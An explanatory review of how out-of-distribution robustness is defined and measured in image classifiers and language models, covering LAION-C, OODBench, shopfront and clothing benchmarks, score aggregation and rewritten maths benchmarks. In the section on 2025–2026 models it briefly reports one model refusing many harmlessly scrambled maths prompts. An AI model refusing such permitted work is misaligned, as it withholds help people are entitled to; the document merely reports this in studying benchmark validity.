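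However, FID compares whole collections, and a model can learn from a small part of one. If 1% of LAION-400M were mosaics, a model would have four million mosaics to learn from, but a test set of only mosaics would still be far from the average LAION image. A test set of ordinary dog photographs would also be some distance away. Comparing the distance of 70 with the distance for undistorted photographs of the same 16 classes would show how much of it comes from the distortions.

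Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on this question, although they intended it to show that the test is solvable. They took a large model pretrained on LAION and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched. The distorted images therefore contained enough information to classify most of them, and the model had not already learned to use it. This would be surprising if LAION had contained many such images. (The starting figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are unreliable. The paper gives 64.4% and 24.6% in one place, but its results by intensity average 12.3% and 45.4%.)

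All this evidence concerns LAION, but several of the models were trained on other data. The training method also matters. Li and colleagues suggest that some models cope with Stickers and Geometric Shapes because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, training had already exposed these models to partly covered objects, even if the original images contained no stickers.

### Defining OOD by failure

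We should not require a model to do badly on a test set before we count that set as OOD. Anyone can measure difficulty without seeing the training data, but under this criterion, any set on which a model did well would stop counting as OOD. The OOD gap would then be large by definition, and no model could be robust to OOD data.

The criterion also misclassifies ordinary data. A test set made only of a model's own errors, like ImageNet-A, would count as OOD for that model even if the images came from the same source as its training data. The criterion would also count Luminance Checkerboard as in-distribution for EVA-G, which scores 97.2% on it, even if the training data contained nothing like that distortion.

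Li and colleagues accept that a high score can mean either that the model generalises well or that the test is not OOD, and they treat difficulty as only one of three indications that a test is OOD. Failure is weak evidence that a shift was missing from the training data. Models usually learn what they see often, but small objects, heavy damage and wrong labels also cause failures.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on model failure to identify OOD cases. It tests models that answer questions about images, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. The photographs come from everyday and driving datasets, and their contents are already known. CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, score how well each object's name fits the image. A model flags an image-object pair as OOD if the name scores below 0.05 or another object's name scores higher. Pairs flagged by both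 models go into the hard set, and those flagged by only one go into the easier set. People then check a sample.

The result is typically an object that is present but not prominent, or one that looks unusual. All ten models that Lin and colleagues tested did worse on the hard pairs than on ordinary ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 65.1% and Gemini's from 91.1% to 63.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

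The choice of how many scoring models to use shows the circularity. Lin and colleagues tried one to four. The tested models generally did worst on the pairs selected by two, and Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that two scoring models came closest to the tested models' true OOD data. They thus used low accuracy to help decide what counted as OOD, and the benchmark then reports low accuracy on OOD data. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with similar models changed the results by about 2 points or less, so the findings don't depend on using those two models in particular. But the replacements also match images with text, and they may have trouble recognising the same objects.

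Lin and colleagues distinguish their data from samples that are merely hard, and some of their evidence doesn't depend on models failing. They applied the same selection rules to the training images of COCO, a widely used photograph collection, and looked up those images in the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the models, they could be confident that the accompanying text mentioned the selected object in no more than 5% of cases. From this they estimate that at least 89% of comparable models would give the same result. That estimate treats the 50 models as independent, although nearly 20 of them belong to one series, InternVL.

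This check supports a narrower claim than "out of distribution" suggests. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose models trained on COCO, so the photographs were in the training data. Text naming the object in question was usually missing. An OOD image here is therefore not an unfamiliar kind of image.

The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so Lin and colleagues had to infer whether the test data were OOD from the fall in accuracy and its similarity to the falls in open models. But small or partly hidden objects would probably cause a similar fall even in a model whose training captions had named them all.

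Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by deciding whether a test set is OOD before they look at the tested model's score, using evidence about the training data or about how the test images were made. A high score can then count as evidence that the model is robust.

### When the training data are secret

Showing that a kind of image was probably in the training data is usually easier than showing that it was absent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images in 2024 and found that 26% were renditions. A model trained on hundreds of millions of similar web images has therefore almost certainly seen millions of renditions, unless its developer filtered them out. ImageNet-R should not count as OOD for such a model without evidence of filtering. The same applies to the Instagram-trained network in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison.

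Even a developer with full access to the training data will find it hard to show that it contains no images of a given kind. If a random sample of $n$ training images contains no mosaics, the 95% upper limit on their share of the data is about $3/n$. Finding none in a sample of 10,000 would still allow a share of up to 0.03%, or 120,000 mosaics in a collection of 400 million. Searching the whole collection with a classifier is better, but the developer has to allow for the images it misses. The strict classifier for renditions found only 41% of the renditions in its test sample.

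Outsiders have fewer options:

- They can collect test images made after the model's training ended. This rules out duplicates but not domain contamination, since a new drawing of a lobster is still a drawing.
- They can invent a distortion and keep it private until they test the model. This is stronger evidence, although the web may contain something similar. It also loses value after publication. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its images or on others made with its code.
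- If the weights are public, they can train the model further on the shift, as Li and colleagues did. A large gain suggests that the model had not learned much about the shift before. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the model may already have generalised well or may have seen similar images in training.
- They can train an open model with and without the domain, as in the 2024 CLIP experiment. This shows how much such data can matter, but one can't subtract the same amount from a closed model's score.

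## Choosing which shifts to test

Even a test set that is clearly out of distribution covers only one of the many ways data can change. A method that helps with one shift may do nothing for another, so the choice of test set often determines which method looks most robust.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared four ways of making an image classifier more robust, and summarised the results for four test sets in a table they call "highly simplified". The version below adds their findings on ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) and StreetView StoreFronts (images of shopfronts). "No" means that they found either no clear benefit or harm.

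| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | ImageNet-A | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Self-attention | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Varied data augmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not tested |

No method helped on every shift. A researcher who tested only on ImageNet-R would recommend augmentation and reject pretraining, while one who tested only on ImageNet-A would do the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. But larger models and augmentation each helped on both of those datasets, and neither helped on the clothing pictures in DeepFashion Remixed.

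### Shopfronts in France

ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference makes a method succeed or fail. StreetView StoreFronts changes one attribute at a time. The images are shopfronts cropped from Google StreetView, and the task is to choose the type of business from 20 classes. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. The ID test set has 10,000 images of the same kind. Each of four OOD sets, also with 10,000 images, changes only the camera, the year or the country. These are the error rates:

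| Training | ID | Older camera | 2017 | 2018 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| With speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 29.5% | 57.4% |
| With style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| With DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% | 59.1% |
| With AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.7% | 55.4% |

ResNet-50's gap is 1.4 points with the older camera and 29.5 points in France. The 95% interval on the smaller gaps is about ±1.2 points, so the true gaps for 2017 and 2018 could be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues found no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year, but French buildings and shopfronts look noticeably different.

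Augmentation barely helped. AugMix lowered the error in France by 1.3 points, but it also lowered the ID error by 0.6. DeepAugment and style transfer both did well on ImageNet-R, but here they raised the error on every set. DeepAugment's gap in France was still 0.9 points smaller than the ordinary network's, because its ID error rose more than its error in France. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation may mainly counteract reliance on texture, or that existing augmentations are not varied enough to imitate a change in building architecture.

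But France also differs from North America in the language of its signs and perhaps in its mix of businesses, and a split by country can't separate these effects. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentations. A larger network or more pretraining might have done better in France.

### Clothing from other angles

DeepFashion Remixed applies the same design to pictures of clothing. The 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, partly covered, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight OOD sets changes one of these attributes. A picture can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision (mAP). It is higher when a model ranks the pictures that contain a given garment above those that don't.

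| Model | ID mAP | Average OOD mAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 22.5 |
| With ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| With AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 23.1 |
| With style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 22.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 23.4 |
| With Random Erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 22.5 |
| With speckle noise | 78.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 |
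| With self-attention | 77.4 | 55.3 | 22.1 |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores mostly rise along with in-distribution (ID) scores, so the gap between them hardly changes. The summary table therefore marks pretraining "no", even though it raised the OOD score by 3.2 points. The pretrained network is still the better choice for classifying OOD images.

The average does not show how results vary between shifts. Pretraining raised mAP from 50.5 to 63.0 on garments that nobody is wearing, but only from 39.4 to 40.0 on small ones. Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate covered objects, raised mAP on heavily covered garments by 1.4 points. Style transfer raised it by 2.0 points, although it has no obvious connection with covering.

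Test sets designed to vary a single attribute probably also differ in other ways, such as which garments they contain. ResNet-50's mAP falls by 26.1 points on garments that are *less* covered than those in training, and it would be surprising if seeing more of a garment made it so much harder to recognise. Its mAP also falls by 28.9 points at medium zoom but only 4.3 at large zoom.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, had tighter control. They describe each image $x$ by attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$, such as shape and colour, so that

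$$p(x, y^{1:K}) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

A shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not what each one looks like. Suppose the task is to name a shape. If most hearts in the training data are red, colour and shape are spuriously correlated. Wiles and colleagues call the shift low-data drift if only a few training shapes are red, and unseen data shift if none are. In all three cases, every combination is equally common in the test data.

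"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods on six datasets, using more than 85,000 trained models. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was training on copies of the images that a neural network had edited to have different attribute values. Under low-data drift, the most consistent method was pretraining on ImageNet. The best method therefore depended on the kind of shift, even though the underlying datasets were the same.

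### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks for the same kind of shift can disagree too. Waterbirds is a popular test for spurious correlations in which most of the training images of waterbirds have water in the background. It is scored by accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which might be waterbirds on land. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods on several such benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which shows objects in varied settings, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points on both benchmarks, so the disagreement did not arise because one benchmark had become too easy to separate them.

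Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of this kind:

1. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different methods should get different scores.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

To measure similarity, they train a network in the ordinary way and again with more weight on the rarer groups. For the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ of the worst test group, they compute

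$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

$K$ is high if reweighting makes the correct labels much more probable, which suggests that the spurious correlation made those images hard. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks probably disagree because they measure different things.

The table gives the standard deviations in points of accuracy. Convergent validity is how fast agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows, so higher is better.

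| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

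Bell and colleagues built two of these benchmarks to check their criteria. Citybirds copies Waterbirds but uses urban and rural backgrounds, and on the third criterion it is as valid as Waterbirds, as it should be. Animals vs. Plants has pictures from Asia and Europe, but a network can hardly identify the continent from a picture, so it has no spurious correlation to exploit. The benchmark correctly fails the third criterion but passes the first two, so those two are not enough by themselves. The difference between passing and failing is also small, since a spread across methods of 2.96 passes and one of 2.16 fails.

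Bell and colleagues put the criteria to a harder test, choosing a method for a new dataset. They compared three rules: pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks, the best average over valid benchmarks, or the best result on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. The second rule beat the first on six of nine datasets. The third was best or tied for best on five of eight. On those eight datasets, the second rule improved on the first by an average of about 0.8 points and the third by 0.3, though the third lost 3.6 points on MetaShift. These results modestly support discarding invalid benchmarks and weakly support relying on the most similar one.

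Researchers still use MultiNLI, a language dataset, for this purpose although it fails the third criterion, for example in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). The criteria also don't suit every OOD test. The set of shopfront photos from the older camera would fail the first criterion, but it is still useful because it shows that changing the camera does little harm.

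### Combining shifts into one score

Researchers who test on several shifts usually want a single ranking at the end, and the way they combine the results can decide it. Suppose two invented models have these accuracies:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Older camera | 90% | 78% |
| Fog | 80% | 72% |
| New country | 40% | 54% |
| Mean | **70.0%** | 68.0% |
| Worst shift | 40.0% | **54.0%** |
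| Weighted 80:15:5 | **86.0%** | 75.9% |
| Weighted 20:20:60 | 58.0% | **62.4%** |

P has the better mean, but Q has the better worst case. In the weighted rows, the weights are the expected frequencies of the camera, fog and country conditions, in that order. P is the better choice if most images will come from older cameras, and Q is better if most will come from new countries. If older cameras and fog are equally common, Q becomes the better choice once new countries account for more than about 42% of the images.

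An unweighted mean still weights each kind of shift by how many test sets of that kind happen to be included. If we add a second new country, where P scores 38% and Q scores 55%, P's mean becomes 62.0% and Q's becomes 64.8%, which puts Q ahead. The type of mean also matters. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests trajectory-prediction models, combines the scores within each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalises very low scores more than an arithmetic mean does. On the original three shifts, P's geometric mean would be 66.0% and Q's would be 67.2%.

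The worst shift is the natural choice if a failure in any condition would be unacceptable. But the result then depends on one test set, which may be small, and the true worst condition may not have been tested. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, give an example with handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. They compared ordinary training with Arjovsky's method, which looks for relations that stay the same across environments. Ordinary training did better on each of the three available environments when it was held out, but Arjovsky's method did better over the full range of environments. Colour was a reliable clue in all the environments they could test, so using it did not lower a model's score in any of the tests.

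Averaging can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. In a set of sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only 250 of the 3,929 images.

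A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the subsets on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The selected images are therefore useful for finding what goes wrong. In wildlife photographs, they included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. Like ImageNet-A, though, they would be an unfair test for ranking models.

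### Predicting accuracy on a new shift

Nobody can test every condition in advance, so it matters whether results on some shifts predict results on others. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) examined this with more than 31,000 networks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one dataset at a time, and tested them on other datasets with the same classes. This gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets across ten tasks.

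For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, Wenzel and colleagues looked for the measurement that best predicted a network's accuracy on the OOD dataset. Among measurements that need only the ID dataset, ID accuracy was the best predictor. Average accuracy on the task's other OOD datasets was a better predictor, and it also helped to predict a measure similar to effective robustness. Accuracy on synthetically corrupted ID images added little to the predictions from ID accuracy, so they advise against using corruptions as a substitute for real OOD data.

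The advantage of OOD data makes sense because the relation between ID and OOD accuracy varied so much. It was nearly linear for some dataset pairs. For others, networks with nearly identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, so ID accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. Wenzel and colleagues never saw higher ID accuracy systematically accompany lower OOD accuracy, but they looked at whole datasets, where such a trend may be hidden.

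The held-out datasets always belonged to the same task as the dataset they predicted. In PACS, for instance, accuracy on paintings and cartoons helps predict accuracy on sketches of the same seven kinds of object. These results do not show that any collection of OOD sets will predict any other. Knowing which network will do best on a new shift also doesn't tell us how well it will do. On the shopfronts, the five networks rank in the same order with the older camera as in France, but their errors are about twice as high in France.

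If researchers use an OOD set to choose between models, they can't also use it as an independent final test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the model. When they compared methods under common rules on seven datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), researchers also often tune methods on validation data with plenty of images from rare groups, which practitioners seldom have.

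### A procedure for choosing

1. List the conditions in which the model will work and estimate how often each will occur. For a shopfront classifier, these might be new countries, older cameras and bad weather.
2. Find or build a test set that changes one condition at a time, and check that the classes and other known attributes stay the same. Then add a set that combines conditions, such as an older camera in a new country, because the separate losses may not add up.
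3. Include shifts that the method was not designed for. A method that trains on blurred images should also face new places and viewpoints. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, warns that a model may come to rely on other such correlations while training reduces its reliance on the targeted one.
4. Before training, decide which shifts to use for choosing models and settings, and keep the rest for the final test. Divide them by kind, so that two types of noise, for example, end up in the same group.
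5. Choose the rule for combining the results before seeing them, and report the accuracy on every shift as well as the combined score.
6. Leave out one shift at a time and see whether the ranking changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for a ranking of language models averaged over 13 datasets. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.905 with the full ranking, although the two datasets that agreed least had a correlation of only 0.33.

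## Measuring the gap in language models

Most language models go through at least two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Developers then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Unlike an ImageNet classifier, which has one known training distribution, a fine-tuned language model has two, and developers often keep the pretraining text secret.

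Researchers therefore usually take "in distribution" to mean the fine-tuning data or, if there was no fine-tuning, a familiar benchmark. They tend to call other datasets OOD, sometimes without checking. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two OOD benchmarks are OOD for the models it tests. But pretraining text can cause domain contamination, as web images can, and may even contain a benchmark's questions and answers.

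### How BOSS selected its shifted datasets

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks. The tasks are judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, finding names in text, answering questions from a passage, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

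The datasets were chosen by three rules. The ID dataset should be large and varied. The OOD datasets should come from different sources and differ in meaning from the ID data. The shifts should be hard, so preference went to datasets on which a model trained on the ID data lost the most accuracy.

For sentiment, they chose Amazon reviews of 29 kinds of product as the ID dataset. They measured the similarity of two datasets by turning each text into a vector with a model called SimCSE, averaging the vectors in each dataset, and taking the cosine of the angle between the averages. Then they trained T5-large, a medium-sized language model, on the Amazon reviews. These are its results on the datasets with the same three labels (positive, negative and neutral):

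| Dataset | Similarity to Amazon (out of 100) | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 90.9% | |
| Yelp reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | 1.7 points |
| SST (film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2% | 15.8 points |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% | 41.0 points |
| DynaSent (adversarial sentences) | 57.3 | 47.4% | 43.6 points |

BOSS uses the last three. Earlier studies often trained models on one set of film reviews, IMDb, and tested them on another, SST. Those two sets have a similarity score of 84.6, so the test involved hardly any distribution shift.

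But similarity does not explain the largest gap. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet T5-large loses 43.6 points on DynaSent and only 1.7 on Yelp. DynaSent deliberately includes sentences that are difficult for models, which probably matters more than the change of source. The third rule also favours datasets on which models do badly, so BOSS gaps are larger than one should expect on a typical new source of text.

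### Lines, bends and a V

Yuan and colleagues also examined how OOD performance changes as ID performance improves. They varied the model's size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of parameters they trained. Nearly all the dataset pairs showed one of three patterns.

The most common pattern was a straight line with a slope below 1, including for all the sentiment and name-finding pairs. This means the gap widens as models improve. For example, if each extra ID point brings 0.6 OOD points, a model that improves from 70% to 90% on the ID data gains only 12 points on the OOD data, so its gap widens by 8 points.

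In question answering, the line bent, with OOD scores rising slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn superficial clues that work only on the ID data, and the task itself later. A baseline fitted only to models below the bend would make every model above it look unusually robust.

The third pattern was a V, mainly in natural language inference. As accuracy on MNLI, the ID dataset, increased, accuracy on an adversarial dataset called ANLI first fell and then rose. One explanation is that models first learn to count the words the two sentences share, which lowers their accuracy on ANLI, and only later learn to ignore this clue. The V is shallow, with ANLI scores between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters is better evidence for the rise, since it scored 90.6% on MNLI and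 46.0% on ANLI.

One pair fitted none of these patterns. On AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that Yuan and colleagues had altered to fool a model, OOD accuracy fell steadily as ID accuracy rose.

### Models with no ID dataset

Yuan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without fine-tuning them. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 85.6% on Amazon and 74.5% on DynaSent when given only an instruction. Its gap is 11.2 points, about a quarter of T5-large's.

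The 11.2 points should not be called an OOD gap, because GPT-3.5-turbo had not been fine-tuned on the Amazon reviews. Either dataset, or both, could have been in its pretraining text. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets are OOD for such models. The only confirmed shift, they write, is one of time, which requires test data released after the pretraining data were collected. But even new film reviews will probably resemble those in the pretraining text.

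The accuracies are still useful for choosing a model. In these 2023 results, fine-tuned models did best on the ID datasets, while the general-purpose models did better on most of the OOD ones.

### One model, seven test sets

Many studies of fine-tuned language models report a single OOD test set per task. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether a good result on one such set implies a good result on another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples from one of two natural language inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested each model on seven other datasets. They removed all pairs labelled "neutral" because the datasets apply that label differently, which left two possible answers and a chance accuracy of 50%.

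These are the accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
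| HANS | Cases where simple heuristics fail | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Examples people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | Finding what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B's gap is 10.1 points on MNLI and 46.4 on PAWS, where it does no better than a coin toss. A researcher who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT 30B, and one who tested only on PAWS would choose OLMo2 32B. (PAWS asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is a slightly different question from whether one follows from the other, so part of the gap may come from the labels.)

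### Partial correlation

Scores on two OOD sets can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task in general. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect in four steps:

1. Save the model at several points during fine-tuning, and test each saved version on the ID set and every OOD set.
2. For each OOD set $d$, fit a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, which leaves a residual $e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$ for each saved version $t$.
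4. Compute the correlation between the residuals of two OOD sets, $\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(\mathbf{e}^{d_1}, \mathbf{e}^{d_2})$.

The residual resembles effective robustness, except that the trend comes from one model at different stages of training and not from many models.

An example with invented scores shows how much this can change the result:

| Version | ID | Test A | A predicted | A residual | Test B | B predicted | B residual |
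|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 58 | 56 | +2 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 4 | 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 62 | 64 | −2 |

The plain correlation between tests A and B is +0.72, but the partial correlation controlling for ID score is −1. Whenever the model does better on A than its ID score predicts, it does worse than predicted on B.

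In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI gave similar results to training on SNLI. They conclude that a claim about generalisation needs evidence from several OOD test sets.

That advice is sound, but some of the changes of sign may be noise. The OPT models score close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and if a model is guessing, its residuals are weak evidence of what it has learned. Correlations of either sign could also arise when a model starts to answer "yes" more often, because its accuracy will rise on test sets where "yes" is usually right and fall on the others.

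The study also covers only one task, two model families and sizes up to 32 billion parameters, and Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the test sets had been in the pretraining text. It compares stages of training within a model, whereas Wenzel and colleagues compared different image networks and found that accuracy on some OOD sets helped predict accuracy on others. Both findings can be true, because differences between networks may be larger and more stable than fluctuations within one training run.

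### Rewriting a familiar benchmark

If a model has no fine-tuning data to serve as the ID set, researchers can compare its score on a public benchmark with its score on a new version of that benchmark. The best-known examples are based on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, from human writers. They matched it to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly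 easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The drops were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time showed almost none. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain its performance.

This comparison has the same form as an OOD gap but a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues modelled it on ImageNetV2 and tried to keep the distribution the same, so that any drop in score would come from the model's familiarity with the old test.

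GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, alters existing problems instead. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. Nearly all of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and they took this as evidence that language models lack genuine logical reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The problem is the small number of originals. For a model with 80% accuracy, 100 problems give a 95% interval of about ±8 points, and 50 variants of one problem are far from 50 independent problems. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a model that gives each template its own difficulty:

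$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 \gamma + u_j$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, $u_j$ is the effect of template $j$, and $\gamma$ measures how large the numbers are. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. A problem with the numbers 6, 40 and 24 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.8, and multiplying all three by ten raises it to 6.8.

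They needed $\gamma$ because the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. When they allowed for this, four of the eight cases were no longer significant. Some of the apparent failures of reasoning were therefore probably failures of arithmetic.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is unaffected, and with 100 templates the test will miss modest drops. Długosz and colleagues also left out the four OpenAI models and the versions of GSM-Symbolic with irrelevant clauses, on which Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops.

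### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are mostly more robust. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. Of the models it discusses, only GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had its performance collapse when the problem included distracting context. Most of the changes in format and wording had little effect on two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

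The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so recent studies often alter harder problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They applied 13 transformations that leave the mathematics unchanged, such as reversing the letters of every word, writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, or interleaving two problems word by word. The prompt explained how to undo each transformation.

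GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the transformed prompts. Five open-weight models had average accuracy drops of up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular transformations.

These drops include more than failures of mathematical reasoning. Refusals counted as wrong answers, although a model that refused might have been able to solve the problem. Answers that ran past 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) also counted as wrong, and decoding a scrambled problem uses up some of that allowance. Golikov and colleagues describe the difficulty as constant, which is true of the mathematics, but the model has to decode the problem before solving it.

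They therefore ran another test without scrambling, in which they put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models still became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, so decoding can't be their only weakness.

Strong models still fail on some altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists drops in performance for frontier models on olympiad-style problems after changes such as renamed variables, irrelevant information and edits by experts. It presents these drops as examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

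### Memorised, harder or fragile?

A drop in score on a rewritten benchmark has at least three possible causes. The model may have memorised answers to the original problems. The new problems may be harder. Or the model's reasoning may be fragile, so that the model fails when an irrelevant detail changes.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of memorisation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 and there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8K problems and assigned the text a high probability, but had almost no drop. A version of Mistral trained with rewards for good solution steps had one of the largest drops, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward process may have leaked correct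 reasoning for GSM8K problems, even if the problems were never in the training data.

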